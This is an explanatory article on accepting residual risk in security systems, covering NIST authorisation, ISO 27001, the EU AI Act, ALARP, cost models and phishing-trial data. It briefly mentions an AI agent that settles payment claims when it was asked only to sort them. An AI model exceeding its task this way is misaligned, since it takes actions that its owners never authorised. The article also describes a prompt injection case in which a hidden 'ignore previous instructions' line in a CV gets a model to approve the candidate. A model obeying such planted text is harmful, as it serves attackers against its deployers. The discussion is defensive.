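# Accepting residual risk in security systems that combine people, software and AI components

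## What residual risk is and where it comes from

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put its chosen protections in place. Every security system has some, because software contains faults that nobody has found yet, staff get tired or are deceived, and a language model can misread a document or follow an instruction that an attacker hid in it. More protection lowers the risk but costs money and causes delay, so at some point the organisation stops adding protection and operates with the risk that remains. Risk acceptance is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to operate with a stated residual risk. Much of the standard guidance on such decisions comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

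A customer of an online household goods company might write to its refund desk to say that a kettle arrived broken, attaching a photograph and a receipt. An AI component (a part of a workflow in which a language model reads, decides or acts) reads the claim and drafts a recommendation. A clerk approves or refuses it, and an ordinary payment program sends any refund. This usually works, but the company can still lose money, customer records or its reputation through the program, the clerk or the model, each of which fails in different ways.

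### The parts of a risk

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) starts from a US government definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". This includes good effects as well as bad ones and doesn't help a refund manager much. NIST's companion volume on enterprise risk management (ERM), *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), is more practical because it describes a risk in terms of an asset, a threat, a vulnerability and an impact.

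An asset is anything of value to the organisation. The refund desk's assets include the money in the refund account and the customers' addresses, and NIST counts people as assets too. A threat is whoever or whatever could cause harm, together with the harmful event, such as a customer claiming that a working kettle is broken, a clerk typing an extra zero, or a flood in the server room. A vulnerability is a condition that lets the threat do damage, such as the desk taking photographs on trust and never asking for the kettle back. The impact is the loss that follows. If any of these is removed, the risk goes away. For example, a shop that inspects every returned kettle before paying won't lose money to a fake photograph.

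A control is any measure, human or technical, that makes a loss less likely or smaller. Some controls are hard limits, which are restrictions that ordinary software enforces regardless of a person's decision or a model's output, such as a cap on the size of a refund. Separation of duties means that no single party can both propose and approve a sensitive action, which is one that can cause serious or irreversible loss, such as paying money, releasing data or changing access rights. Least privilege means that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. For example, a component that reads complaints should not have the payroll password. Defence in depth means using several controls so that one failure does not by itself cause the loss.

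Risk before controls is the risk the company would face if the desk paid whatever customers asked for. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. NIST measures the size of a risk as exposure, which is the likelihood of the event multiplied by its impact. Comparing exposure before and after controls requires an estimate of how well the controls work in practice. If the company requires a second approval but the second approver approves every request, the residual risk is about what it was before the requirement.

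### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), another volume in the NIST series, illustrates them with entries from an invented risk register, an organisation's list of its risks.

Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that creates it. In one example, a manufacturer refuses to connect its factory systems to any other network because an intruder who altered the 3D-printing instructions could ruin a large share of its goods. The manufacturer therefore gives up remote maintenance. Reducing a risk means adding controls, as the refund desk does when it caps payments.

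Transferring a risk means arranging for someone else, usually an insurer, to bear part of the loss. The invented company insures itself against the losses it would suffer if a natural disaster cut its communications. An insurer can replace money but, as Quinn and colleagues point out, not customers' trust. NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* contains two senses of the term: the risk left after security measures, and the risk left after all responses, including insurance. Theft insurance reduces only the second, because thieves succeed as often as before. Anyone who signs for a residual risk should know which of the two the figure measures.

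In one example of acceptance, a computer stands in a reception area that is often unstaffed. The register lists the likelihood of theft, before controls, as 75% and the loss as $2,000, for an exposure of $1,500. The owner confirms that the machine holds no confidential information, adds a lock cable, still thinks theft is likely, and accepts the risk. The risk owner, the person answerable for a risk and for the decision to accept it, must still monitor it in case conditions change. In US federal agencies, the decision to run a whole system belongs to what NIST calls the *authorizing official*, a senior official who formally takes responsibility for the system's level of risk. The risk limit is the loss or probability of loss above which the organisation will not accept a risk; NIST's nearest term is risk tolerance.

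Elsewhere NIST lists five responses, because it separates sharing a risk from transferring it. Every version includes acceptance, which is unusual because it is still needed after some of the other responses. Reducing or insuring a risk leaves a remainder, and the organisation must then accept that remainder or give up the activity. Quinn and colleagues count ignoring the remainder as passive acceptance. They write that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know what serious risks lower managers were accepting. Some risks cannot be accepted at all. For example, the law on health data prohibits keeping customers' pharmacy records on an unencrypted laptop, even if a manager thinks the risk is small.

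### How software, people and AI components fail

Software can fail because of flaws in the product or errors in its setup. The payment program might have a bug that pays a refund twice when the connection drops at the wrong moment. Or the program might work correctly, but with a cap that the administrator entered in the wrong currency. Either way, the failure recurs whenever the same conditions arise, but once someone notices it, a correct repair normally ends it.

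People make mistakes, fall for deceptions, or act dishonestly. A tired clerk approves the wrong claim, a second believes a caller posing as the regional manager, and a third pays false refunds to his cousin. The damage can look identical in the accounts. One of NIST's hospital examples groups malicious and tricked insiders together, since either could alter a pharmacy record and cause a patient to get the wrong medicine. But NIST also warns that accidental and intentional acts call for different evaluation, treatment and monitoring. Training may help the first two clerks. The third already knows the rules, so stopping him depends on separation of duties, which fails if he recruits the approver.

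AI components make plain mistakes too, such as misreading the date on a receipt or stating a returns policy that the company does not have. They can also exceed their instructions. For example, if the company asks an agent, which is an AI component that can use tools, to sort the backlog by urgency, the agent might also settle the urgent claims if it has access to the payment tool. This can happen without outside interference, but outsiders can also interfere through the text that the component reads.

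In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in material that an AI component reads, to make the component do what the attacker wants. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model acts on it.

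Prompt injection works because developers join their own instructions and an outsider's document into a single prompt. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the whole prompt, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the two. SQL injection, a database weakness, looks similar, but programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a complete fix and advises risk owners to plan for a residual risk. To judge the impact, he advises assuming that an attacker can do anything that direct access to the component's tools would allow. A refund desk that lets its model issue payments should therefore estimate its possible loss as if every customer who writes in could issue them.

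### Accidents, adversaries and the size of the loss

A tired clerk's errors fall more or less anywhere, and last year's count is a fair guide to this year's if the work has not changed. An adversary chooses where to attack. Suppose a clerk examines large claims and the desk approves small ones without review. Honest mistakes still occur in both groups, but a fraudster works out the threshold and keeps filing claims just below it. Because attackers can keep trying, an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work in a test, means little unless the testers state how many attempts they allowed.

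Past losses are a poorer guide to what an adversary will do. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that attackers may leave a weakness alone because they have an easier way to get the same thing. Watching over someone's shoulder for a password may take far more effort than guessing it, so attackers may not try it until guessing stops working. If a refund desk has never lost money through its AI component, the component may be sound, or attackers may have found it easier to fool a clerk. Switching methods also takes effort, and Herley thinks probability estimates can still be very useful when they allow for realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and resources.

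Another weakness of exposure is that it is an average, so it does not show how large a single loss could be. For a natural disaster that cuts communications, Quinn and colleagues put the likelihood at 10% and the impact at $1.5 million, which gives an exposure of $150,000. On those figures, the company will lose either nothing or $1.5 million. NIST therefore separates the loss per occurrence from the loss per year, and warns that a moderate loss every week may add up to more than a rare disaster. Even then, the company can budget for the weekly loss, whereas the disaster may put it out of business.

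Estimators therefore ask about extremes as well. In another NIST example, an expert estimates that a successful phishing attack, in which a fraudulent message deceives an employee, would cost $35,000 at best, $50,000 most likely and $80,000 at worst. The simple average is $55,000. The $80,000 is still only one person's estimate of the worst case. Later losses can also exceed the initial cost. After a data breach, for example, lost contracts and regulators' fines can cost more than investigation and repair. At the refund desk, the average loss comes mostly from small overpayments, while the worst case might be the release of the whole customer file. Spot checks on claims would help prevent overpayments but not the release of the file.

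### Secure against what, and until when

Security is already a relative term in official usage. A glossary from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, defines adequate security as security commensurate with the risk and the magnitude of the harm. Herley gives a logical reason why the word "security" needs a qualifier.

A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because that claim extends into the future. A system that nobody has broken into may be sound, or it may not yet have faced a capable attacker. Herley mentions that he used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. His experience does not prove the password safe, nor does it refute the people who call it unsafe, since they never said when the break-in would come.

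One successful attack can disprove the claim that a set of controls is sufficient. To disprove the claim that a control is necessary, a critic would have to produce a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New evidence can therefore justify adding a control but never removing one, so controls accumulate. Herley's main example is password advice. He could find no organisation that backed its rules on length, special characters and regular changes with evidence of better outcomes. He accepts that the rules may have value, but says nobody gets feedback on whether they do.

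Weaker claims have the same problem. If a company says only that a control improves security, and customers with and without it then fare equally well, the company can always reply that the control, like a lifeboat, helps only in an emergency that has not happened yet. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful and proposes, drawing on the philosophy of science, that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. This approach suits claims that a set of controls is sufficient, but if Herley is right, it cannot help with claims that a control is necessary, because no counterexample to those can be found.

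Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a control should make a visible difference, and so what evidence would disprove a security claim. "The refund desk is secure" could become "Over the next year, customers who can write anything in a refund request, but have no staff login, will not extract more than a stated sum in refunds they are not owed." Because this version specifies a threat, a period and a limit, events can prove it wrong, and a risk owner can accept or refuse it.

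A testable claim may still take a very long time to test. Herley reckons that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a countermeasure works would probably mean watching millions of users for several years. The refund desk can learn its rate of small overpayments within months. But its records will probably contain no theft of the whole customer file for years, whether the controls are good or bad, so the company has to estimate that risk from other sources.

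## Deciding who may accept a risk and how much is acceptable

A risk owner can accept or refuse a testable claim about the refund desk, but the company still has to decide which manager may accept the risk and how large a loss is acceptable. Official rules specify in detail who signs, but mostly leave the acceptable loss for the organisation to decide.

### The signed decision in US federal agencies

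A US federal agency may not put a computer system into operation until a senior official has formally accepted its risk. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) describes this procedure in its authorisation step. NIST wrote it for government, but a household goods company could follow much the same order.

The system owner, the manager responsible for the system, starts by assembling a package of evidence. It contains the security and privacy plans, which describe the controls, assessors' reports on whether those controls work, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known faults and planned repairs. In June 2026 NIST widened its guidance on system plans to include one for supply-chain risk, as it announced in *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*. This would matter to a refund desk that buys its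 model from an outside developer.

The authorising official then determines the risk. The official needs more than the package, because the system owner may not know that payroll depends on the same payment program as the refund desk. A person or group that NIST calls the risk executive supplies broader information, including the organisation's risk tolerance and the links between systems. The official also decides how independent the assessors must be. If the people who built the refund desk also tested it, the official has reason to discount a good result.

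The official then decides how to respond to each risk. If the official wants a fault repaired, the assessors retest the control after the repair and add the new finding to their report without erasing the old one. If the official accepts the fault, it stays in the report and staff watch for changes in the threat, vulnerability, likelihood or impact.

Finally, the official signs an authorisation or a refusal. An authorisation includes conditions and either an end date or a schedule of reviews. For example, an official might authorise a one-month trial of a new refund model with a few users and extra logging. A refusal keeps a new system out of operation or halts one that is already running. The official then reports the decision to others in the organisation so that they can consider the system's risk alongside the other risks they carry.

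Under NIST's (2021) guide to the step, a deputy can do all of this work except approve the package and accept the risk. This rule fits the step's purpose, which NIST gives as accountability. Authorising officials usually control the system's budget or answer for the work it supports, so they can pay for another control or stop the activity. A deputy who can do neither has little choice except to sign. Delegating acceptance would also bring back the problem Quinn and colleagues described, in which senior leaders don't know what risks lower managers accept.

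NIST also bars the system owner from being the authorising official, because of the conflict of interest. The head of the refund desk, whose bonus may depend on fast refunds, should not decide whether fast refunds are safe enough. In federal agencies the authorising official must be a government employee. Software may compile the package and recommend repairs, but it cannot accept the risk.

At CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, only the chief information officer may accept risk, and does so for every system in production. This makes it clear who is answerable, but one person who signs for every system must rely heavily on summaries, and the managers who know a system's weaknesses best are often the ones who want it approved.

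NIST has a separate form of approval, the authorisation to use, for a system that another organisation runs. The customer's official reads the provider's authorisation package, asks for more controls or information if necessary, and accepts the risk to the customer's own data. The provider's earlier acceptance doesn't replace this decision. A company that rents an AI component is in a similar position, because the developer may have accepted the model's risks without knowing that the company would connect the model to a refund account.

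### ISO/IEC 27001 and the EU AI Act

Many private companies follow ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to set criteria for accepting risk, identify its risks and their owners, estimate likelihood and consequences, and compare the results with the criteria. Once the organisation has chosen its controls, the risk owners must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

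The ISO/IEC approach spreads the decision among the people who own particular risks, whereas NIST gives it to one official for a whole system. A finance manager might accept the overpayments at the refund desk while the head of customer data accepts, or refuses, the risk to the customer file. Each knows the subject better than a distant executive would. However, the clauses on risk treatment don't bar the manager who benefits from the system from being the risk owner. A company that follows ISO/IEC can add NIST's separation of these roles, and probably should for sensitive actions.

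*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to take measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable". This judgement must cover both each hazard and the system as a whole, so a provider cannot pass a system merely because each of its faults looks minor.

Under the same article, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give users information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore can't leave a dangerous design unchanged and rely on a warning in the manual. Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

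These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, entering into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in products already covered by EU safety law. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the stand-alone group includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. A model that scores job applicants would therefore usually fall under the Act's high-risk rules, while one that sorts claims for broken kettles probably would not.

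NIST, ISO/IEC and the EU all require a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable, but none gives a general numerical limit, so an organisation has to get its limit from another source.

### A stated limit

The simplest method is to write down a limit before anyone estimates the risk. The refund company might refuse to accept expected losses of more than $60,000 a year from false refunds, or any realistic chance of losing more than $500,000 in one event. Setting the limit first matters because a manager who has already promised to launch a system will be tempted to judge its risk acceptable, however large it is. A written limit also lets an outsider check the decision and stops two managers in the same company from applying very different standards.

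Managers can stay within a limit by dividing up the risk. If ten departments each accept an expected loss of $60,000, the company has accepted $600,000, perhaps without anyone deciding to. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total, much as Article 9 requires a judgement of the whole system as well as each hazard. A company can derive a maximum single loss from its cash reserves, but the annual limit is harder to justify without one of the methods below.

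### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law starts from a duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". This test is usually called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained how it applies the duty in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

HSE classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. It suggests that a worker's risk of death becomes unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, the suggested boundary is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below about 1 in a million a year, for either group, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for further reductions. It presents these numbers as guidelines to be applied with judgement.

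In the tolerable region between those bounds, the employer must keep adding controls until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. It requires the employer to adopt a control even if it costs somewhat more than it saves. The law sets no exact ratio, but in evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested that costs could reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public.

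HSE's figures measure deaths, so a refund desk cannot use them for money, but it can use the same structure. The company could refuse any arrangement that might lose more than $500,000 in one event, ignore risks expected to cost a few hundred dollars a year, and require managers to keep looking for reasonable controls on the risks in between. A manager with an expected loss of $55,000 and a limit of $60,000 could stop reducing the risk if only the limit applied, but under ALARP must still install a $1,000 payment cap if it would save $10,000 a year.

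*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act's "acceptable residual risk" in the light of ALARP. This would give providers a more definite test, which is whether the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But this is a proposal by legal scholars, and Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion.

### Cost against expected loss

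An economist would usually tell the company to keep spending on security until the next dollar spent saves less than a dollar of expected loss. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked this out formally in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The expected loss without extra spending is therefore vL. If the company spends z, the probability of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is:

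[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is the amount spent. The company should choose the z that makes the difference largest. This method treats the residual risk, S(z, v) × L, as acceptable because the company has already bought every control worth its price.

Suppose false refunds would cost the company an average of $100,000 a year without further controls, and that spending z dollars a year on controls reduces the expected loss to $100,000 ÷ (1 + z/25,000). Spending $25,000 halves the expected loss to $50,000, for a total cost of $75,000. Spending another $25,000 reduces the loss only to about $33,300 and raises the total cost to about $83,300. The best choice is to spend $25,000 a year and accept the remaining expected loss of $50,000.

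Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of functions for S and proved that in both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the refund company, the bound is about $36,800. The result is an upper bound, though people sometimes repeat it as advice to spend 37%. In the example, the best amount is 25% of the expected loss.

The 1/e bound depends on how spending reduces the risk. In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Jan Willemson (2006) constructed a case that meets the model's general conditions and justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. The model assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk a little less than the one before. But a hard limit, such as a payment cap, has no effect until it is fully in place, when it removes a large part of the possible loss at once. For such controls, the company should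 compare the price of the whole control with the whole reduction in expected loss, and ignore the 1/e figure.

The model also covers only a single decision in a single period, and it assumes that the probability of an attempt does not change when the company improves its defences. In practice, fraudsters may move to another company or find another way in. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company cares only about average losses, so they exclude catastrophic ones. Under these assumptions, the method has a clear advantage over a stated limit, because a manager can use it to see that a control is not worth buying.

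Small differences in wording can change whether a risk is accepted. CMS describes acceptance as the right response when reducing a risk would cost more than its potential impact. An agency might face a 1% annual chance of losing $100,000 and be able to remove that risk with a control costing $10,000 a year. The control costs less than the potential impact, so the agency would not accept the risk under CMS's wording. But the expected loss is $1,000 a year, so the agency would not buy the control under Gordon and Loeb's rule.

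### Comparison with a risk already accepted

A company can also compare a new risk with one it already accepts. If its clerks have overpaid claims by about $40,000 a year and the directors have knowingly accepted this, a new arrangement that handles the same volume of claims and loses $30,000 a year seems hard to refuse. French railway engineers use a rule of this kind, which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. The method avoids some guesswork because it draws on experience. It also discourages people from expecting a new system to be perfect when they tolerated faults in the old one.

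However, nobody may ever have accepted the old risk. The directors may never have seen the $40,000 figure, or may have seen it and lacked the money to act. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues similarly warned against treating the risks society has tolerated as proof of what it finds acceptable. The comparison also has to cover the same kinds of loss. A model that makes fewer overpayments than a clerk may still carry a larger risk if it can release the whole customer file, which a clerk who reads one claim at a time cannot easily do.

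### Payment fraud as a tolerated loss

The payments industry is probably the best-known example of an industry that accepts a measured rate of loss. Banks and card companies could stop more fraud by refusing more payments, but they would also turn away honest customers. In a joint report of December 2025, the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at about €4.2 billion in 2024, roughly 0.002% of the value of all payments.

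EU rules state how low a payment provider's fraud rate must be for it to skip a security check. Providers normally have to check a customer's identity in two ways for an online payment, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. A 2018 regulation lets a provider skip this for online card payments of up to €100 that look low-risk, as long as its fraud rate on such payments is no more than 0.13% by value. The permitted rate falls to 0.06% for payments up to €250 and 0.01% for payments up to €500, so the limit is strictest where a single loss is largest. A provider that exceeds the rate for two quarters in a row automatically loses the exemption.

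A refund desk could copy that arrangement but shouldn't copy the 0.002%, because this average includes very large transfers between companies, which have little in common with refund claims for household goods. The tolerance also depends on features of payment fraud that many other risks lack. There are millions of payments, most losses are small next to a bank's income, and customers report much of the fraud within weeks, so a provider can see its loss rate rising and respond. A company that leaks its customer file has no similar series of small losses to warn it, and it cannot recall the data afterwards.

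### Rare disasters and guessed probabilities

All four methods can use expected loss, but because it is an average, it can obscure the risk of a rare disaster. A loss of $1,000 every week and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing $52 million both have an expected loss of $52,000 a year, but only the second could bankrupt the refund company.

The usual remedy is to set a separate limit for the worst single event. In addition to its limits on risk to each individual, HSE suggests that a risk of 50 or more deaths in one accident is intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The refund company could likewise set one limit for average annual losses and another for any loss that exceeds its reserves. Enforcing the second limit with a hard cap, such as a daily maximum on total refunds, is often easier than arguing about how improbable the disaster is.

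The probabilities may be little better than guesses. ISO/IEC requires repeated assessments to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", but consistency is much easier to achieve than validity. If every assessor in a company uses the same table, which rates data theft as "unlikely", their results will agree even if that rating is wrong.

A risk owner can sometimes avoid needing a precise probability by calculating the point at which a control breaks even. A control that costs $20,000 a year and would prevent a $2 million loss pays for itself if the annual probability of that loss is above 1%, so the owner only has to decide whether the probability is above 1%. If the estimates run from 3% to 10%, the owner can buy the control without settling the exact number. If they run from 0.1% to 5%, the owner cannot decide from expected loss, and should say so and use the worst-case limit or ALARP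 instead.

### When insurance or a contract moves the risk

Some managers hope to avoid the problem by having an insurer or contractor pay for losses. This works for a given loss if it is financial, the policy or contract covers it, the limit is high enough, and the other party can and will pay. Under a policy with a $1 million limit and a $50,000 deductible, the company still pays the first $50,000 of a loss and everything above the limit.

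Policy wording matters even more when a system has an AI component. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many US insurers use, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for directors' liability and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI by the policyholder. Not every policy contains these exclusions, and some insurers, including Munich Re, sell cover specifically for AI systems that perform badly. A risk owner therefore has to read the company's own policy before subtracting insurance from the residual risk.

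Older insurance terms can also leave gaps in coverage. Many crime policies cover payments that an employee is tricked into making, often with a lower limit than for other theft. If an attacker's hidden text causes an AI model to make the payment, the insurer may argue that no employee was deceived. Cyber policies have exclusions too. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most severe attacks by states.

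Contracts with suppliers have similar limits. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid, often over the previous year. If a company pays $30,000 a year for a model and loses $400,000 through it, the company bears at least $370,000 of the loss under such a cap, even if the supplier admits fault. A contract with the supplier also doesn't bind the company's customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable to a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

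### Accepting a risk that other people bear

The person who accepts a risk may lose little if it goes wrong. If the refund company leaks its customer file, the manager who signed may face an awkward meeting and the company may pay a fine, but criminals can then impersonate the customers. A calculation that counts only the company's losses will justify spending too little on protecting them. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended their model to include the losses that a breach causes to outsiders in a 2015 paper, *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, and the best amount of spending went up.

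Banking offers some evidence that organisations manage risk less carefully when others bear the losses. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) compared disputes over cash machines in the US and Britain. In the US, a bank had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, the customer generally had to prove the bank wrong. Anderson reports that British banks became careless and ended up with more fraud. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the burden of proof caused the difference, but it is a plausible explanation.

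NIST asks the authorising official to consider harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency, but it gives those outsiders no part in the decision. HSE protects outsiders more concretely by setting a ceiling on risk to the public that is a tenth of its ceiling for workers. A company could similarly set a separate, lower limit for its customers' losses and refuse to offset those losses against its own savings.

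A regulator can also move the loss back to the party that controls the risk. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Receiving banks previously had little financial reason to check whether a new account belonged to a fraudster, but now they lose money when they miss one.

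## Estimating how often people fail

Every method of setting a limit needs an estimate of how often things go wrong. To estimate how often people fail, a company needs to count both the failures and the occasions on which somebody could have failed. Published security figures often include only the failures. For example, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and finds a human element in 62% of them. Because this is a share of breaches, a company with careful staff and excellent software could have the same percentage as one with careless staff and terrible software. The figure therefore doesn't help a refund manager estimate the chance that a clerk will be deceived next year.

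Researchers can get both counts for deception by sending employees fake attacks. Evidence on honest mistakes is older and relies more on expert judgement, while evidence on dishonesty consists mostly of discovered cases.

### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial covering 19,789 full-time employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months of 2023. Each month the hospital sent every employee one fake phishing message, and anyone who clicked its link failed.

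The hospital randomly divided the staff into five groups of roughly 3,950. In four groups, an employee who clicked saw a training page with either general advice or advice about the message that had just fooled them, given either as plain text or as interactive questions. In the control group, an employee who clicked saw only an error page. The hospital also varied the order of the messages between employees, so that a run of easy messages late in the trial would not look like an effect of training.

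Failure rates depended mostly on the message. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice telling them to reset a suspended Outlook account, compared with about 10% for a building evacuation notice, 19% for a traffic ticket, 28% for a dress code change and 31% for a change to the vacation policy.

Training made much less difference. On average, trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. After adjusting for the message, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of failure by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%. The effect is probably real but too small for a manager to rely on. The vacation message drew clicks from 31.0% of the control group and from 29.9% to 32.0% of each trained group.

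One reason may be that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is only because more careful people finish training, since employees who finished the plain-text pages did no better than those who didn't. Their argument is only suggestive, because finishing the interactive version meant answering every question, which may have selected a more careful group than clicking a button under a page of text.

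The hospital also requires an annual security course. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an even less encouraging result from an earlier trial at another organisation. The trial followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and offered training to half of those who clicked. In the half offered training, 801 people clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the other half. A risk owner therefore has little reason to reduce an estimated click rate by much just because staff have had this kind of training.

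### Clicks, reports and repeat clickers

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 192,840 fake phishing messages that a large research university sent to 19,341 employees. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the messages and reported 5.6% as suspicious. Where the researchers could measure it, only 3.0% of messages led the recipient to submit a username and password, so the click rate is a poor estimate of how often passwords are stolen. The messages date from 2016 to 2020, before attackers could use language models to write phishing messages, so today's rates may be higher.

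Employees who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap seems to reflect lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of clicking on the next message by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The gap is even larger for reporting. Employees who had reported one message reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else.

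Training may increase reporting more than it reduces clicking. In Verizon's 2025 figures, which DomainTools (2025) discusses, the reporting rate was about 21% after recent training, compared with a base rate of 5%. These figures don't come from a randomised trial, though, and companies that train often may also make reporting easier.

In Verizon's newest data, the median click rate in simulations using voice calls or text messages is 40% higher than in email simulations. The medians are 2% for phone and 1.4% for email, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement from a company that sells such simulations. The phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

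The 1.4% is the median of many campaigns, and their messages may have been easier to recognise, so it doesn't mean that a typical company's staff are about nine times as careful as the university's. At UC San Diego Health, the click rate in the same workforce was 1.8% for one message and 31% for another.

### When an attacker writes to a hundred employees

An attacker often needs to deceive only one employee. If each employee has a probability p of being deceived, and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one of n employees is deceived is:

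1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 2% and the attacker writes to 100 employees. Each has a 98% chance of resisting, so the chance that all of them resist is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has an 87% chance of deceiving at least one. The table below repeats the calculation for other rates, counting a click as a success.

| Chance that any one employee fails | 10 employees | 100 employees |
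|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (median email simulation) | 13% | 76% |
| 2% (median phone simulation) | 18% | 87% |
| 12.5% (average in Hydari and colleagues) | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 30.8% (vacation message at UC San Diego Health) | 97% | over 99.9% |

Halving each employee's chance of being deceived from 2% to 1% lowers an attacker's chance of deceiving at least one of 100 employees only from 87% to 63%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would need an individual rate of about 1 in 2,000. Even the least successful message at UC San Diego Health deceived about 1 in 55 people. A company with 100 employees should therefore expect that somebody will be deceived, and use least privilege and hard limits to restrict what an attacker can do through that person.

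The failures are not independent, because everyone receives the same message. Suppose half of an attacker's messages each fool 4% of recipients and the other half fool nobody. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a single message fools at least one of 100 employees falls to about 49%. That drop offers little reassurance, because an attacker who sends five different messages has about a 97% chance of fooling at least one employee.

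Employees also differ in how easily they are deceived. If ten of the 100 each have a 20% chance of being deceived and the rest have none, the average is again 2%, and the attacker's chance of deceiving at least one is 89%, slightly higher than before. But an attacker who can identify those ten has the same chance with only ten messages, which the security team is less likely to notice.

The hospital trial allows a rough check on the assumption that one person's failures across repeated attacks are independent. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The average failure rate was about 13% per message, so if failures were independent, nearly two-thirds of employees would have clicked by then. The lower observed figure is consistent with some people clicking repeatedly, as they did at the university.

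Defenders can use the same formula. If each recipient has a 5.6% chance of reporting a message, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients will report it is over 99%. However, the report must reach someone who can act on it before the attacker uses a stolen password. Neither the click rate nor the reporting rate measures how long that takes, so a company should time it in its own drills.

### Honest error

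For decades, engineers have estimated how often people make honest mistakes, especially in nuclear power. In their method, human reliability analysis, an assessor divides a job into tasks, looks up a base error rate for each type of task, then adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure, poor displays or inexperience.

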